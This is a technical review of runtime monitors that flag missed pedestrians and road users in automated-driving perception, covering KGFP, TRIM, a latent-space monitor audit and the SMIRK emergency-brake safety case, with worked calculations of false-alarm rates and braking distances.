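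*CoDS* (2026) builds its map from sensor data shared by several vehicles. It assigns a low reliability to places where the vehicles' features differ. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) also combines data from several vehicles. If one of them fails to detect a car that others report, the method lowers the probability that the corresponding grid cells are occupied. Both methods need other connected vehicles nearby, and there may be none on an empty road at night.

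*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted artificial objects into street images at random positions. Whether the detector Grounding DINO overlooked an object depended more on the object's position than on what it was. Each scene had consistent blind spots, but their positions differed between scenes, so a map of weak places can't be drawn up once and reused.

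### What a planner can do with a location

Many monitors still assess the frame as a whole. *LFA* (2026), a monitor for camera detectors, is trained on frames labelled as errors if the detector missed any object. It gives the same warning whether the detector missed a person on the road ahead or a car parked in a side street.

If a monitor marks where in the image a pedestrian may have been missed, the planner can work out how far away that place is. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the near edge of a doubtful patch of road is 60 pixels below the horizon, that edge is 1.5 × 1,000/60 = 25 metres away. An error of ten pixels would put it anywhere between 21 and 30 metres. If only a head is visible above a parked car, the image gives the direction but not the distance, and the planner has to assume that the person is just behind the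 car.

If the planner knows the distance to the doubtful patch, it can choose a speed that still allows a gentle stop before reaching it. If the brakes take hold after half a second and slow the car at 3 m/s², a car 25 metres from the patch should go no faster than 39 km/h. At 50 metres the limit is 57 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h does not have to slow down yet, and the next few frames may resolve the doubt before it has to. A warning for the whole frame gives no distance, so the planner must either slow the car every time or risk not stopping in time.

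The planner can also ignore doubtful areas that the car will not reach. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor compares the outputs of perception models only within a zone that depends on the car's speed, direction and steering angle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest. In its example, the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

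The shape of the region matters a great deal. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, calculate the whole area that a car's body will sweep along its planned path. On a bend, this area is wider than the car because the corners swing out. In a simulator, they placed a cylinder at the outer edge of the area and drove towards it at up to 30 km/h on straight roads and bends.

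A LiDAR monitor using their corridor detected the cylinder in every trial, and the car always stopped in time. With a simpler parallelogram, the monitor also detected the cylinder in every trial, but the car hit it in 36.1% of them because the cylinder entered the region too late. A strip traced by the car's two rear corners missed the cylinder in 57.74% of trials, mostly on tight bends. A planner that checked for doubtful areas in the wrong region could fail in the same ways.

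The cylinder stood still, but a pedestrian can walk into the corridor from outside. A car at 50 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to cover 25 metres, and in that time someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.7 metres. At that distance, the planner should widen the corridor by at least 2.7 metres on each side, or 5.4 metres to allow for a child running at 3 m/s. On a city street, the wider region would include much of the pavement and many more false alarms.

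Knowing where a miss is likely is also less useful when the doubtful area is very large. At night, Wang and Wijesekera's map marked more than a third of the image, which may well include the road ahead for minutes at a time. The car would then have to drive more slowly for that whole time, much as it would after a warning for the whole frame.

Robots that move more freely can sometimes avoid the doubtful area. In *DroneDiffusion*, Valuev, Zhura and colleagues (2026) give an indoor drone's planner a map of glare, glass and reflections. The average reliability along its paths was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a planner that considered only geometry. A separate obstacle check, not the reliability map, roughly halved the collision rate of their learned planner. In *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (2026), the navigation system keeps moving where its map is reliable and requests a new observation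 when poor reliability prevents it from choosing an action. A car can rarely steer around glare from a low sun, but slowing down gives it time for more observations before it reaches the doubtful stretch of road.

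## An alarm that compares the detector with a general vision model

A monitor can also assess the image as a whole without locating the problem. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, by Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, describes one such monitor, KGFP, which compares the detector's internal features with those of a general vision model and warns when the two don't match. The paper came out in March 2026 and then appeared in the proceedings of the computer vision workshop *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (CVF, 2026).

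### Unusual images and missed people

A monitor in a car has to identify when the pedestrian detector has missed somebody. Much of the research on monitoring neural networks instead concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data a network was trained on. Networks generally do worse on such inputs, but an unusual image does not necessarily mean that the detector has missed somebody.

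Suppose a detector was trained only on summer street images, and a man in a dark coat crosses the street in the snow. The image is unusual, but the detector finds him because he stands out clearly. The same detector may miss a woman bending down between two parked cars on a sunny afternoon, even though the street looks like thousands in the training data. A monitor that checked only for unusual images would raise a false alarm in the first case and no alarm in the second.

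Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how well detecting unusual images catches the errors of image classifiers. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unusual images and count how many classification errors it caught. When the unusual images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. It caught even fewer when the unusual images showed familiar objects but the researchers had blurred, brightened or manipulated the images to deceive the network.

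The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. One classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images and still right on 80.4% after the researchers doubled their brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, also distinguishes unusualness from error and calls it a rough proxy at best.

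Even unusual images are hard to detect from a network's own features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A standard measure of distance from the features of the training images detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

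### Two descriptions of one image

KGFP uses DINO as its general vision model. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO, training one network to predict another's output for a different view of the same picture. The training used no human labels, so DINO was not restricted to the features that help a detector draw boxes. Before KGFP, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues had used general language and vision-language models in *DECIDER* to predict the errors of image classifiers.

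KGFP takes internal features from the detector, YOLOv8, at three scales. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, these are grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. It also takes DINO's single summary of the image, a list of 768 numbers. Zimmermann and colleagues leave both models unchanged and train a much smaller network of 2.6 million parameters to compare them. This network first combines the detector's three scales and relates them to DINO's summary. Two encoders then produce a list of 64 numbers for the detector and another for DINO.

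Each list defines a direction in a 64-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle θ between the two directions u and v measures how well they agree:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If each list had two numbers instead of 64, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, or an angle of 16°. The lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) would give 0.6, or 53°. KGFP accepts an image if the cosine is above 0.843, or an angle of less than about 32.5°, so it would accept the first pair and give a warning for the second.

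The outputs of the two encoders do not naturally agree, so training has to determine when they do. Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on labelled photographs and kept only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.5. They labelled a photograph safe if every person in it had a matching box with an IoU above 0.5, and unsafe otherwise. A photograph in which the detector found nine of ten people therefore gets the same label as one in which it found none. The loss function is lower when the angle between the two encoders' outputs is small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

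Two unrelated lists should also form a wide angle. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by about 0.125. The chance that it exceeds 0.843 is less than one in a million billion. An unfamiliar scene that scrambles either list should therefore trigger a warning. This principle is attractive because a detector that recognises nothing reports nothing by default.

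However, trained networks do not produce random directions. When Li and colleagues showed their network dogs, the resulting features were close to those for cats. An unfamiliar scene could similarly produce two lists that resemble those of a familiar, safe scene, and only a test can show whether it does.

### The test and its 5%

The main test used 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO, with 10,777 labelled people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all the labelled people, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that KGFP accepted. KGFP does not change the detector's boxes, so the improvement comes entirely from setting aside photographs in which the detector did badly.

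Zimmermann and colleagues report this result "at 5% FPR", a false positive rate of 5%. This is a false-alarm rate, the share of safe photographs that KGFP rejects. We can tell because they treat a rate of 0% as equivalent to having no monitor. If the rate were the share of unsafe photographs that KGFP accepts, a rate of 0% would leave no missed people. The share of all photographs that KGFP rejects must be considerably higher than 5%.

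That share matters because any monitor can improve its results by rejecting more inputs. Researchers call it selective prediction when a system may decline to answer. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs for which the system gives an answer, and risk as the average error on those inputs. *SelectiveNet* (2019) points out that a developer can trade one for the other. A monitor that rejected everything except a few well-lit portraits could reach a recall of 100% and still be useless.

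The results do not include KGFP's coverage, but the published figures limit what it could be. YOLOv8 found about 6,930 people in total. Even if all of them were in accepted photographs, where it found 84.5% of the people present, those photographs would contain at most about 8,200 people. That leaves at least 2,576 people, or 24% of the total, in rejected photographs. The true figure is higher if YOLOv8 found anyone in the rejected photographs.

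The same calculation gives a more favourable result for the misses. YOLOv8 missed about 3,850 people, and at most 1,271 of them can be in accepted photographs. KGFP therefore gave warnings for photographs containing at least two thirds of the people the detector missed. In the accepted photographs, the detector still missed 15.5% of the people.

The alternatives to KGFP did much worse. Three of them were standard methods for detecting unusual inputs, applied to YOLOv8's features. One of these, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), measures the distance between an image's features and those of the k-th most similar training image. With these three methods, recall in the accepted photographs was 65.1% to 65.5%. Rejecting photographs at random would give about 64.3%. Their AUROC for telling unsafe photographs from safe ones was 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.93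 for KGFP.

This fits the distinction between unusual images and missed people, since the COCO test photographs are similar to those YOLOv8 was trained on. YOLOv8 missed people even though there was little unusual in the photographs to detect. The comparison also favoured KGFP, which learned from examples of both safe and unsafe photographs, while its three rivals learned only from safe ones. A fairer comparison was with a set of small networks that learned from the same labels as KGFP but received only DINO's summary. They reached 69.1%, so DINO alone is evidently not enough to predict YOLOv8's misses.

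### How much the general model contributes

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested KGFP with parts removed or replaced. Recall in the accepted photographs fell from 84.5% to 82.3% without any of the attention layers that combine the features, and to 83.7% when an ordinary small network replaced the angle. Two of the six combinations of embedding size and training procedure reached only 65.1% and 67.1%, hardly better than no monitor, so the method needs careful tuning.

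The choice of general model made little difference. Four models with 86 to 427 million parameters scored between 84.4% and 85.1%. DINO scored 85.1% in this comparison but 84.5% in the main test, which suggests that differences of less than a point may be due to chance, including the 0.8 points gained by using the angle.

None of these comparisons shows how well KGFP would work without a general model. Finding out would require training a monitor on the same safe and unsafe labels using only YOLOv8's features. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that both sources of features are essential, but they show only that DINO's features are insufficient without the detector's. Two other monitors suggest that a detector's own features can be quite informative.

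*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) describes a forerunner of KGFP for traffic signs. When a detector missed a sign, its internal feature maps often still showed strong activity at the sign's position, but other places without a sign were active too. For each active region where the detector has reported nothing, the alarm therefore takes the strongest response in each of 4,640 feature channels. A small classifier uses these values to decide whether the region contains a missed sign.

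At a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs, 90% of the alarms were correct on Belgian street images and 91% on German ones, although training used only Belgian images. For a rival network that examined the detector's rejected boxes as pictures, the figure was 49% on the Belgian images. In simulated fog, the share of correct alarms fell to 77% on the Belgian images and 79% on the German ones. The 80% figure excludes missed signs that left no active region. Unlike KGFP, the alarm also marks where the missed sign is.

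*LFA*, the monitor for camera detectors that gives one warning for a whole frame, uses labels much like KGFP's but covers vehicles as well as people. It averages the features from each of the four stages of the detector's backbone and learns how much weight to give each stage. On KITTI, its AUROC was 0.84 with one detector and 0.91 with another. On BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images, it was 0.72 and 0.80. These values are lower than KGFP's 0.93, but the two monitors were tested on different images and detectors, so we can't tell from the values which is better. LFA has 1.8 million parameters, takes less than a millisecond and needs no second large model.

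KGFP's main comparison also leaves out a monitor that uses only the detector's confidence scores, which the tests of LFA included. In those tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85, and in one case on BDD100K it came within 0.01 of LFA's. Such a monitor might also do well on COCO, where YOLOv8 discarded every box with a score below 0.5. Some of the people YOLOv8 missed probably had a well-placed box just below that threshold, and checking the discarded boxes takes almost no computation.

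### Cartoons, tattoos and bad weather

Zimmermann and colleagues then tested KGFP on images unlike its training data. They used COCO-O, a collection of 6,782 images in six categories that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered from the internet. Five categories contain drawings, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects such as toys and origami, and the sixth contains real photographs taken in rain, snow and fog. KGFP kept the limit it had used for ordinary photographs, as it would have to in a car that meets new conditions and has no labelled examples of them. The table gives YOLOv8's recall in the accepted images.

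| Images | No monitor | KGFP | Nearest-neighbour method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Average of the six unusual categories | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

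The paper's closing section gives KGFP's recall as 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its average recall for the new kinds is 34.2%. The nearest-neighbour method averaged almost as much, 32.8%, and did better than KGFP on sketches and handmade objects. In the cartoons that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 missed about four people for each one it found. KGFP would have rejected nearly all of these cartoons if unfamiliar images reliably produced unrelated directions.

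The AUROC results were more encouraging, averaging 0.80 over the six categories for KGFP and 0.69 for the nearest-neighbour method. KGFP was clearly better at ranking unsafe images above safe ones, so much of the problem seems to come from the fixed limit, which was too lenient for images on which the detector nearly always fails. A separate limit for each condition might help, but only if the car could tell which condition it was in, and Taylor and colleagues found this difficult in fog.

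The weather photographs are the most relevant of the six categories to driving, since the others include cartoons and tattoos. On the weather photographs, KGFP reduced the share of people missed from 33.9% to 28.6%, a cut of about a sixth, compared with more than half on ordinary photographs. On its own, YOLOv8 did slightly better in bad weather than on ordinary photographs, perhaps because people photographed in snow or rain are often large and central in the picture. Mao and colleagues found the opposite for an older detector, Faster R-CNN, whose average precision over all 80 COCO classes fell from 37.4% on ordinary photographs to 25.1% in bad weather. Whether results worsen in bad weather can therefore depend on the detector and the objects counted.

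### What would change in a car

The false alarm rate of 5% applies to everyday photographs. In driving video from a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the same rate would mean an average of 1.5 false alarms per second when the detector misses no one. Averaging over several frames would remove only some of them, because successive frames look alike. The rate could also change, because Zimmermann and colleagues set the limit on photographs from the collection used to train YOLOv8, and a detector usually misses fewer people in images it has already seen. LFA avoids this problem by training on images that the detector has not seen.

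The label is also a problem in busy streets. If a detector misses each person independently with a probability of 10%, a frame with one person is unsafe 10% of the time, and a frame with ten people is unsafe 65% of the time. A correct monitor would therefore warn almost continuously on a crowded shopping street, mostly because of people on the pavement whom the car will never come near. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may be too coarse, and suggest predicting the number of missed people or their positions instead.

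Running DINO beside the detector also takes time. The paper describes the overhead as significant but gives no measurements, and it proposes checking only some frames. If KGFP checked every tenth frame at 30 frames a second, a miss could go unnoticed for a third of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres in that time, which is about the distance by which the car in the earlier example stopped short of the pedestrian.

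The delay and the false alarms would matter little if a developer ran KGFP on recorded drives to choose which frames human annotators should examine. An annotator would spend a few seconds on each false alarm, and each correct warning would provide an example of a missed person for the next round of training.

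## An alarm that reads a LiDAR detector's internal activity over time

A monitor that examines one image at a time, like the one in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, cannot use changes between frames. When a van gradually hides a cyclist, the detector's evidence weakens over several frames, each of which may look ordinary by itself. *TRIM*, which Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati of Queen's University Belfast published in October 2026, presents a monitor that tracks a LiDAR detector's internal activity over several frames to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user ahead. The monitor needs no second large model and leaves the detector unchanged.

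Researchers have monitored the internal activity of neural networks since at least 2018, when *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* proposed recording which neurons near a classifier's output are on or off for every training example the classifier gets right. The monitor warns when a new input produces a pattern too different from all the recorded ones, so it detects unusual inputs rather than failures. If patterns may differ by at most one neuron and the only recorded pattern is 10110 (1 for on, 0 for off), the monitor accepts 10010 but warns about 00010.

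Later monitors learned from a detector's actual errors. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023) trained a second network on the last-layer activations of a camera detector to flag frames where the detector's average precision fell below 0.5. On BDD100K, the network missed 24% of these frames, but only 11% after the researchers set the weakest 75% of the activations to zero. Average precision over many objects can stay high even when the detector misses one pedestrian, so the group later trained its monitors on misses instead.

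### From laser points to a probability

A LiDAR's laser pulses produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The TRIM researchers used the nuScenes street recordings. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports that the LiDAR on the recording cars has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second and records up to 70,000 points per turn. An object three metres away can produce 12,000 points, but one at 80 metres produces at most 100.

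CenterPoint, the detector that TRIM monitors, arranges the LiDAR points on a grid seen from above and looks for the centres of objects. Like a camera detector, it produces feature maps in its inner layers, with one grid of numbers per channel. Processing all these grids for several frames would take a lot of computation, so TRIM reduces each channel to five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 128 channels from the network's first block and 256 from the second, so it describes each frame with 384 × 5 = 1,920 numbers.

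These five statistics don't record where the activity occurs, so they would stay the same if it appeared behind the car instead of in front of it. Yet the monitor has to assess a corridor that starts at the car and is 50 metres long and 11 metres wide (5.5 metres to each side), an area of 550 square metres. A circle with a radius of 50 metres around the car covers about 7,850 square metres, so the corridor makes up only 7% of the surroundings that the statistics summarise.

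A small temporal convolutional network then processes the numbers from four successive frames, which are half a second apart and so cover 1.5 seconds. It applies learned filters along the sequence, using only current and past frames, and calculates the probability that the detector has missed something in the corridor. The network takes 0.16 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor, and calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. A car at 50 km/h moves less than two centimetres during both steps together.

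### What counts as a miss

To train and test the monitor, the researchers compared CenterPoint's output with the human labels. They marked a frame as an error if at least one labelled road user in the corridor had no detection of the same class within three metres. These road users fall into eight classes: cars, trucks, construction vehicles, buses, trailers, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. A missed trailer at the kerb therefore counts as much as a missed child in the lane, and the published results do not show how well the monitor works for pedestrians alone. A warning also does not indicate where in the corridor the miss is.

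Three metres is a generous tolerance for a person. If a pedestrian is standing in the car's lane and the detector places them 2.9 metres to the side, the frame counts as correct, although the planner may treat the lane as clear. Any detection with a score above 0.1 also counts, even if the car's software would ignore a score that low.

The corridor's size is more sensible. In the time a car at 50 km/h takes to drive the length of the corridor, a person can just walk from its edge to its middle, although a running child could come from twice as far away.

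### What the extra frames contribute

The test used 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, none of which had been used to train or adjust the monitor. Each method's limit was set low enough to catch 95% of the frames with a miss. The last column below gives the share of frames without a miss in which the method raised a false alarm at that limit.

| Method | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
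| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to similar training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM's statistics, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM's statistics, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence method gives a warning when the highest score in a frame is low, and it did worse than guessing. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati suspect this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects. If each detected object had a 20% chance of a score above 0.9, a frame with three objects would have a 49% chance of containing such a score, and a frame with 20 would have a 99% chance. The highest score is therefore usually high in a busy street, where there are also more people and vehicles for the detector to miss. Reversing the rule, so that a high score triggers the warning, would give an AUROC of 0.564.

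This is a weak baseline for TRIM, because it reduces the detector's whole output to one number and is not trained. The trained confidence monitor in the tests of *LFA* did much better. On BDD100K, it outperformed two monitors that used only the detector's last layer, for both detectors tested.

The gain from using four frames is small but probably real, since the one-frame version used the same features, labels and training settings. How large the gain would be elsewhere is less clear. The same monitor reached an AUROC of 0.736 on the validation scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes, a bigger difference than the extra frames made. The 0.704 is also the best result from seven combinations of layers that the researchers compared on the test scenes. With all three layers they examined, four frames raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692 but left the false alarm rate at 95% recall almost unchanged,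 at 83%.

Longer sequences of up to eight frames hardly improved the AUROC. This suggests that the monitor benefits from the most recent frames but does not track a long decline in the detector's performance.

In another test, the monitor predicted whether the detector would miss something in a later frame. The AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds, about the same as for the current frame. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. The results do not show how early a warning would come before a new miss, because a detector that is missing a parked car now will often still be missing it 1.5 seconds later. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor could therefore score well by recognising misses that have already begun.

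### From false alarm rates to warnings

Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contain a miss and 5,101 do not. Multiplying these totals by the published rates gives the number of warnings at four settings.

| Frames with a miss that get a warning | False alarm rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct | Share of all frames with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 28% |
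| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% | 55% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% | 68% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% | 79% |

The frames represent about 50 minutes of driving. At the 95% setting, a car that slowed down at every warning would drive slowly for 39 of those minutes. In 32 of those 39 minutes, the detector would have missed nothing in the corridor. A permanently lower speed would give nearly the same result without a monitor. Warnings issued at random in 79% of the frames would catch 79% of the misses, so the monitor adds 16 percentage points.

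At the 50% setting, the car would slow down for 14 minutes, ten of them unnecessarily. Passengers might put up with that, but the car would also drive at normal speed for almost four minutes while the detector was missing at least one road user in the corridor, which is half of all the time affected by misses. The monitor alone is not a good reason to slow down at any setting in the table.

Using four frames instead of one removes about 300 false alarms at the 95% setting, which raises the share of correct warnings from 17% to 18%. Random warnings would be correct 15% of the time.

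These counts depend on how often the detector misses something. Caesar and colleagues hand-picked interesting scenes with dense traffic, roadworks, jaywalkers and other difficult situations, so misses are probably rarer on an ordinary drive. If 1% of frames contained a miss and the rates stayed the same, about 2% of the warnings would be correct at the 50% setting, and just over 1% at the 95% setting. Misses could also be more common in these recordings than with a better sensor, because an object gets a label even if only one LiDAR or radar point falls on it, and a detector has little chance of recognising a pedestrian from one point.

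A carmaker would also have trouble choosing the monitor's threshold. For the figures above, the researchers chose each threshold using the labels of the test frames, which a car on the road does not have. When they fixed the threshold at a probability of 0.5 instead, the monitor caught an average of 66% of the misses over three training runs that differed only in their random starting values, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

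### Which layers contain the evidence

The monitor worked best when it read the first two blocks of the detector together, with an AUROC of 0.704. Adding the "neck", a later part that prepares the features for the final detection step, lowered this to 0.692. On its own, the second block gave 0.694, the first 0.661 and the neck 0.637.

A plausible reason is that the early layers have finer grids, so a pedestrian who reflects only a few laser points may still leave a trace there that later processing blurs or removes. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for a monitor that was given the complete grids instead of statistics. On nuScenes, the AUROC was 0.933 with a middle layer and 0.892 with the last one.

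Camera detectors differ somewhat. With one of them, LFA relied most on the second of four layers for KITTI and on the third for BDD100K, and it barely used the first layer for either. A developer would have to repeat the comparison for each detector and type of road.

The 0.933 can't be compared directly with TRIM's 0.704 because the tasks were very different. In the earlier experiment, a frame counted as an error if the detector had missed any object at any distance. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) report in *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* that 98% of the nuScenes frames are errors by this definition, so they counted only misses inside an ellipse around the car, 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. All the results below are for CenterPoint on nuScenes.

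| Where a miss counts | Frames with a miss | Information given to the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 98% | complete grids, middle layer | 0.93 |
| In the ellipse | 75% | complete grids, last layer | 0.81 |
| In the ellipse | 75% | statistics, last layer | 0.73 |
| In the corridor ahead | 15% | statistics, two early blocks, four frames | 0.70 |

When 98% of the frames contain a miss, the remaining 2% are probably quiet streets with little to overlook. A monitor can rank the frames well just by recognising those streets, which is no use for monitoring the road ahead. TRIM has the lowest AUROC in the table, but its definition of a miss is the most useful.

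In the ellipse, complete grids gave clearly better results than statistics, which suggests that TRIM loses valuable information when it discards the positions. The researchers avoided complete grids because of the computation needed to process them over several frames. But in the 2024 experiment on layers, a monitor using one complete middle layer needed only two milliseconds per frame on a graphics card. That is fast enough for a car, so it would be worth testing such a monitor on TRIM's corridor, even if it used only the current frame.

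### Missed people or crowded streets

A monitor can predict misses without detecting any trace of the missed person. It may have learned to recognise situations in which misses are common, such as crowded streets. In an invented example, half of all frames are crowded and 25% of those contain a miss, while the other half are quiet and 5% of those contain one. Overall, 15% of the frames contain a miss, as in the TRIM test. A monitor that could only tell crowded frames from quiet ones would reach an AUROC of 0.70, almost exactly TRIM's result, even though it could not tell which crowded frames contained a miss.

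In a September 2026 audit of a closely related problem, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested whether a monitor gains anything from access to a network's internal activity, also called its latent space. They studied LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path. For each system, they trained monitors on internal activity, on information available outside the network, and on both together. The outside information was the finished lane map for LaneSegNet, and the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left", for VAD.

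| What counts as a failure | Internal activity | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map wrong by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path ends more than 10° off the driver's direction | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
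| Planned path passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The values are AUROCs. Internal activity predicted failures, in some cases very well. But outside information predicted them at least as well, apart from a negligible difference in the last row, and adding internal activity to it brought no statistically clear improvement. For VAD, this is partly expected, since a planned path is bound to carry information about its own error. That explanation does not apply to the road boundary or to other road users, whose positions the outside monitor did not receive.

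The result for direction is the most relevant to crowding, but the monitors had mainly learned to tell turning from driving straight. Internal activity predicted VAD's direction errors with an AUROC of 0.910. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, and the driving command alone gave 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where most of the errors occurred, all the monitors performed close to chance.

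The audit did not include an object detector or compare crowded scenes with quiet ones, so it does not prove that TRIM has the same weakness, but there are reasons to suspect it. Frames with a miss apparently contain more objects, and TRIM's statistics cover the car's entire surroundings, so they should reflect how crowded a scene is. Extra frames would also help the monitor estimate crowding more accurately. TRIM was not compared with a monitor trained on the number, scores and distances of the detected objects, which is the kind of baseline that Advani and colleagues recommend.

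Adding TRIM's statistics to such a monitor would show whether they contribute anything new. A second test would calculate the AUROC separately for groups of frames with similar numbers of objects. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5 in each group, TRIM would be using extra computation only to estimate how many objects are present. If it stayed near 0.7, the detector's early layers would probably contain some evidence of the road users the detector had missed.

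Recognising a crowded street still has some value, because a car should drive more carefully there. But the detector's ordinary output already shows this, so the planner can slow the car without another network.

### A warning as one piece of evidence

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati describe TRIM as a supervisory signal that needs little computation, not as a guarantee of safety. They say it should complement other evidence and not raise an alarm by itself. Their results support this view, because at 99% recall every version they tested raised a false alarm in more than nine out of ten frames where the detector had missed nothing.

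A miss occurred in 15% of all test frames, but in 27% of those where the monitor gave a warning at the 50% setting. At the 95% setting, the absence of a warning is more informative. The monitor gave no warning in about 1,275 frames, and about 46 of them (3.6%) contained a miss. That is much lower than 15%, but still too high for a planner to increase speed just because there is no warning.

The signal could be more useful for checking a specific suspicion. Suppose a camera detector reports a pedestrian where the LiDAR detector finds nothing, and the LiDAR detector has been wrong in 10% of such cases. If the sensor disagreement and the TRIM warning are independent evidence, a warning at the 50% setting raises the chance of a LiDAR error to about 19%. The camera also provides a position, which TRIM does not, so the planner can slow down for that location. But sensor disagreements and TRIM warnings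 may both become more common in a crowded street, which would make the combined evidence weaker than this calculation suggests. The researchers plan to combine monitoring signals from cameras and LiDAR, which would let them measure how much the two overlap.

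## A safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake

No single monitor or test can show that a braking system is safe, so a developer has to combine many pieces of evidence. Developers usually do this in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as a test result or a review, so that an assessor can challenge any step.

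Few complete safety cases for systems with neural networks are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 documents, from a description of the operating conditions to a log of known errors.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the software sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian and draws a box around them, a second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. A few simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check, and it then brakes at full force.

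### Two hazards and their limits

The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian and braking hard for no reason are both hazards that can be fatal. The driver can still brake in the first case but has no chance to counteract the second.

Borg and colleagues turned the hazards into numerical limits. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one phantom detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The limit on phantoms is much stricter because a driver who is watching the road can brake when the detector misses a pedestrian. The operator in Tempe, however, looked up only about a second before the impact.

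Borg and colleagues took most of the limits from earlier research. One limit, a correct detection rate of 93%, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed in simulation that this rate was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

### Three people to learn from

The safety case covers only easy conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Simulator scripts generated 4,928 scenes in which one of eight human figures crossed the road or moved along it. In another 100 scenes, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road.

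The detector learned from three of the human figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The final test used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran this test. Using different figures for the test was a good decision, because the simulated scenes are so alike that a detector could otherwise have done well by memorising them.

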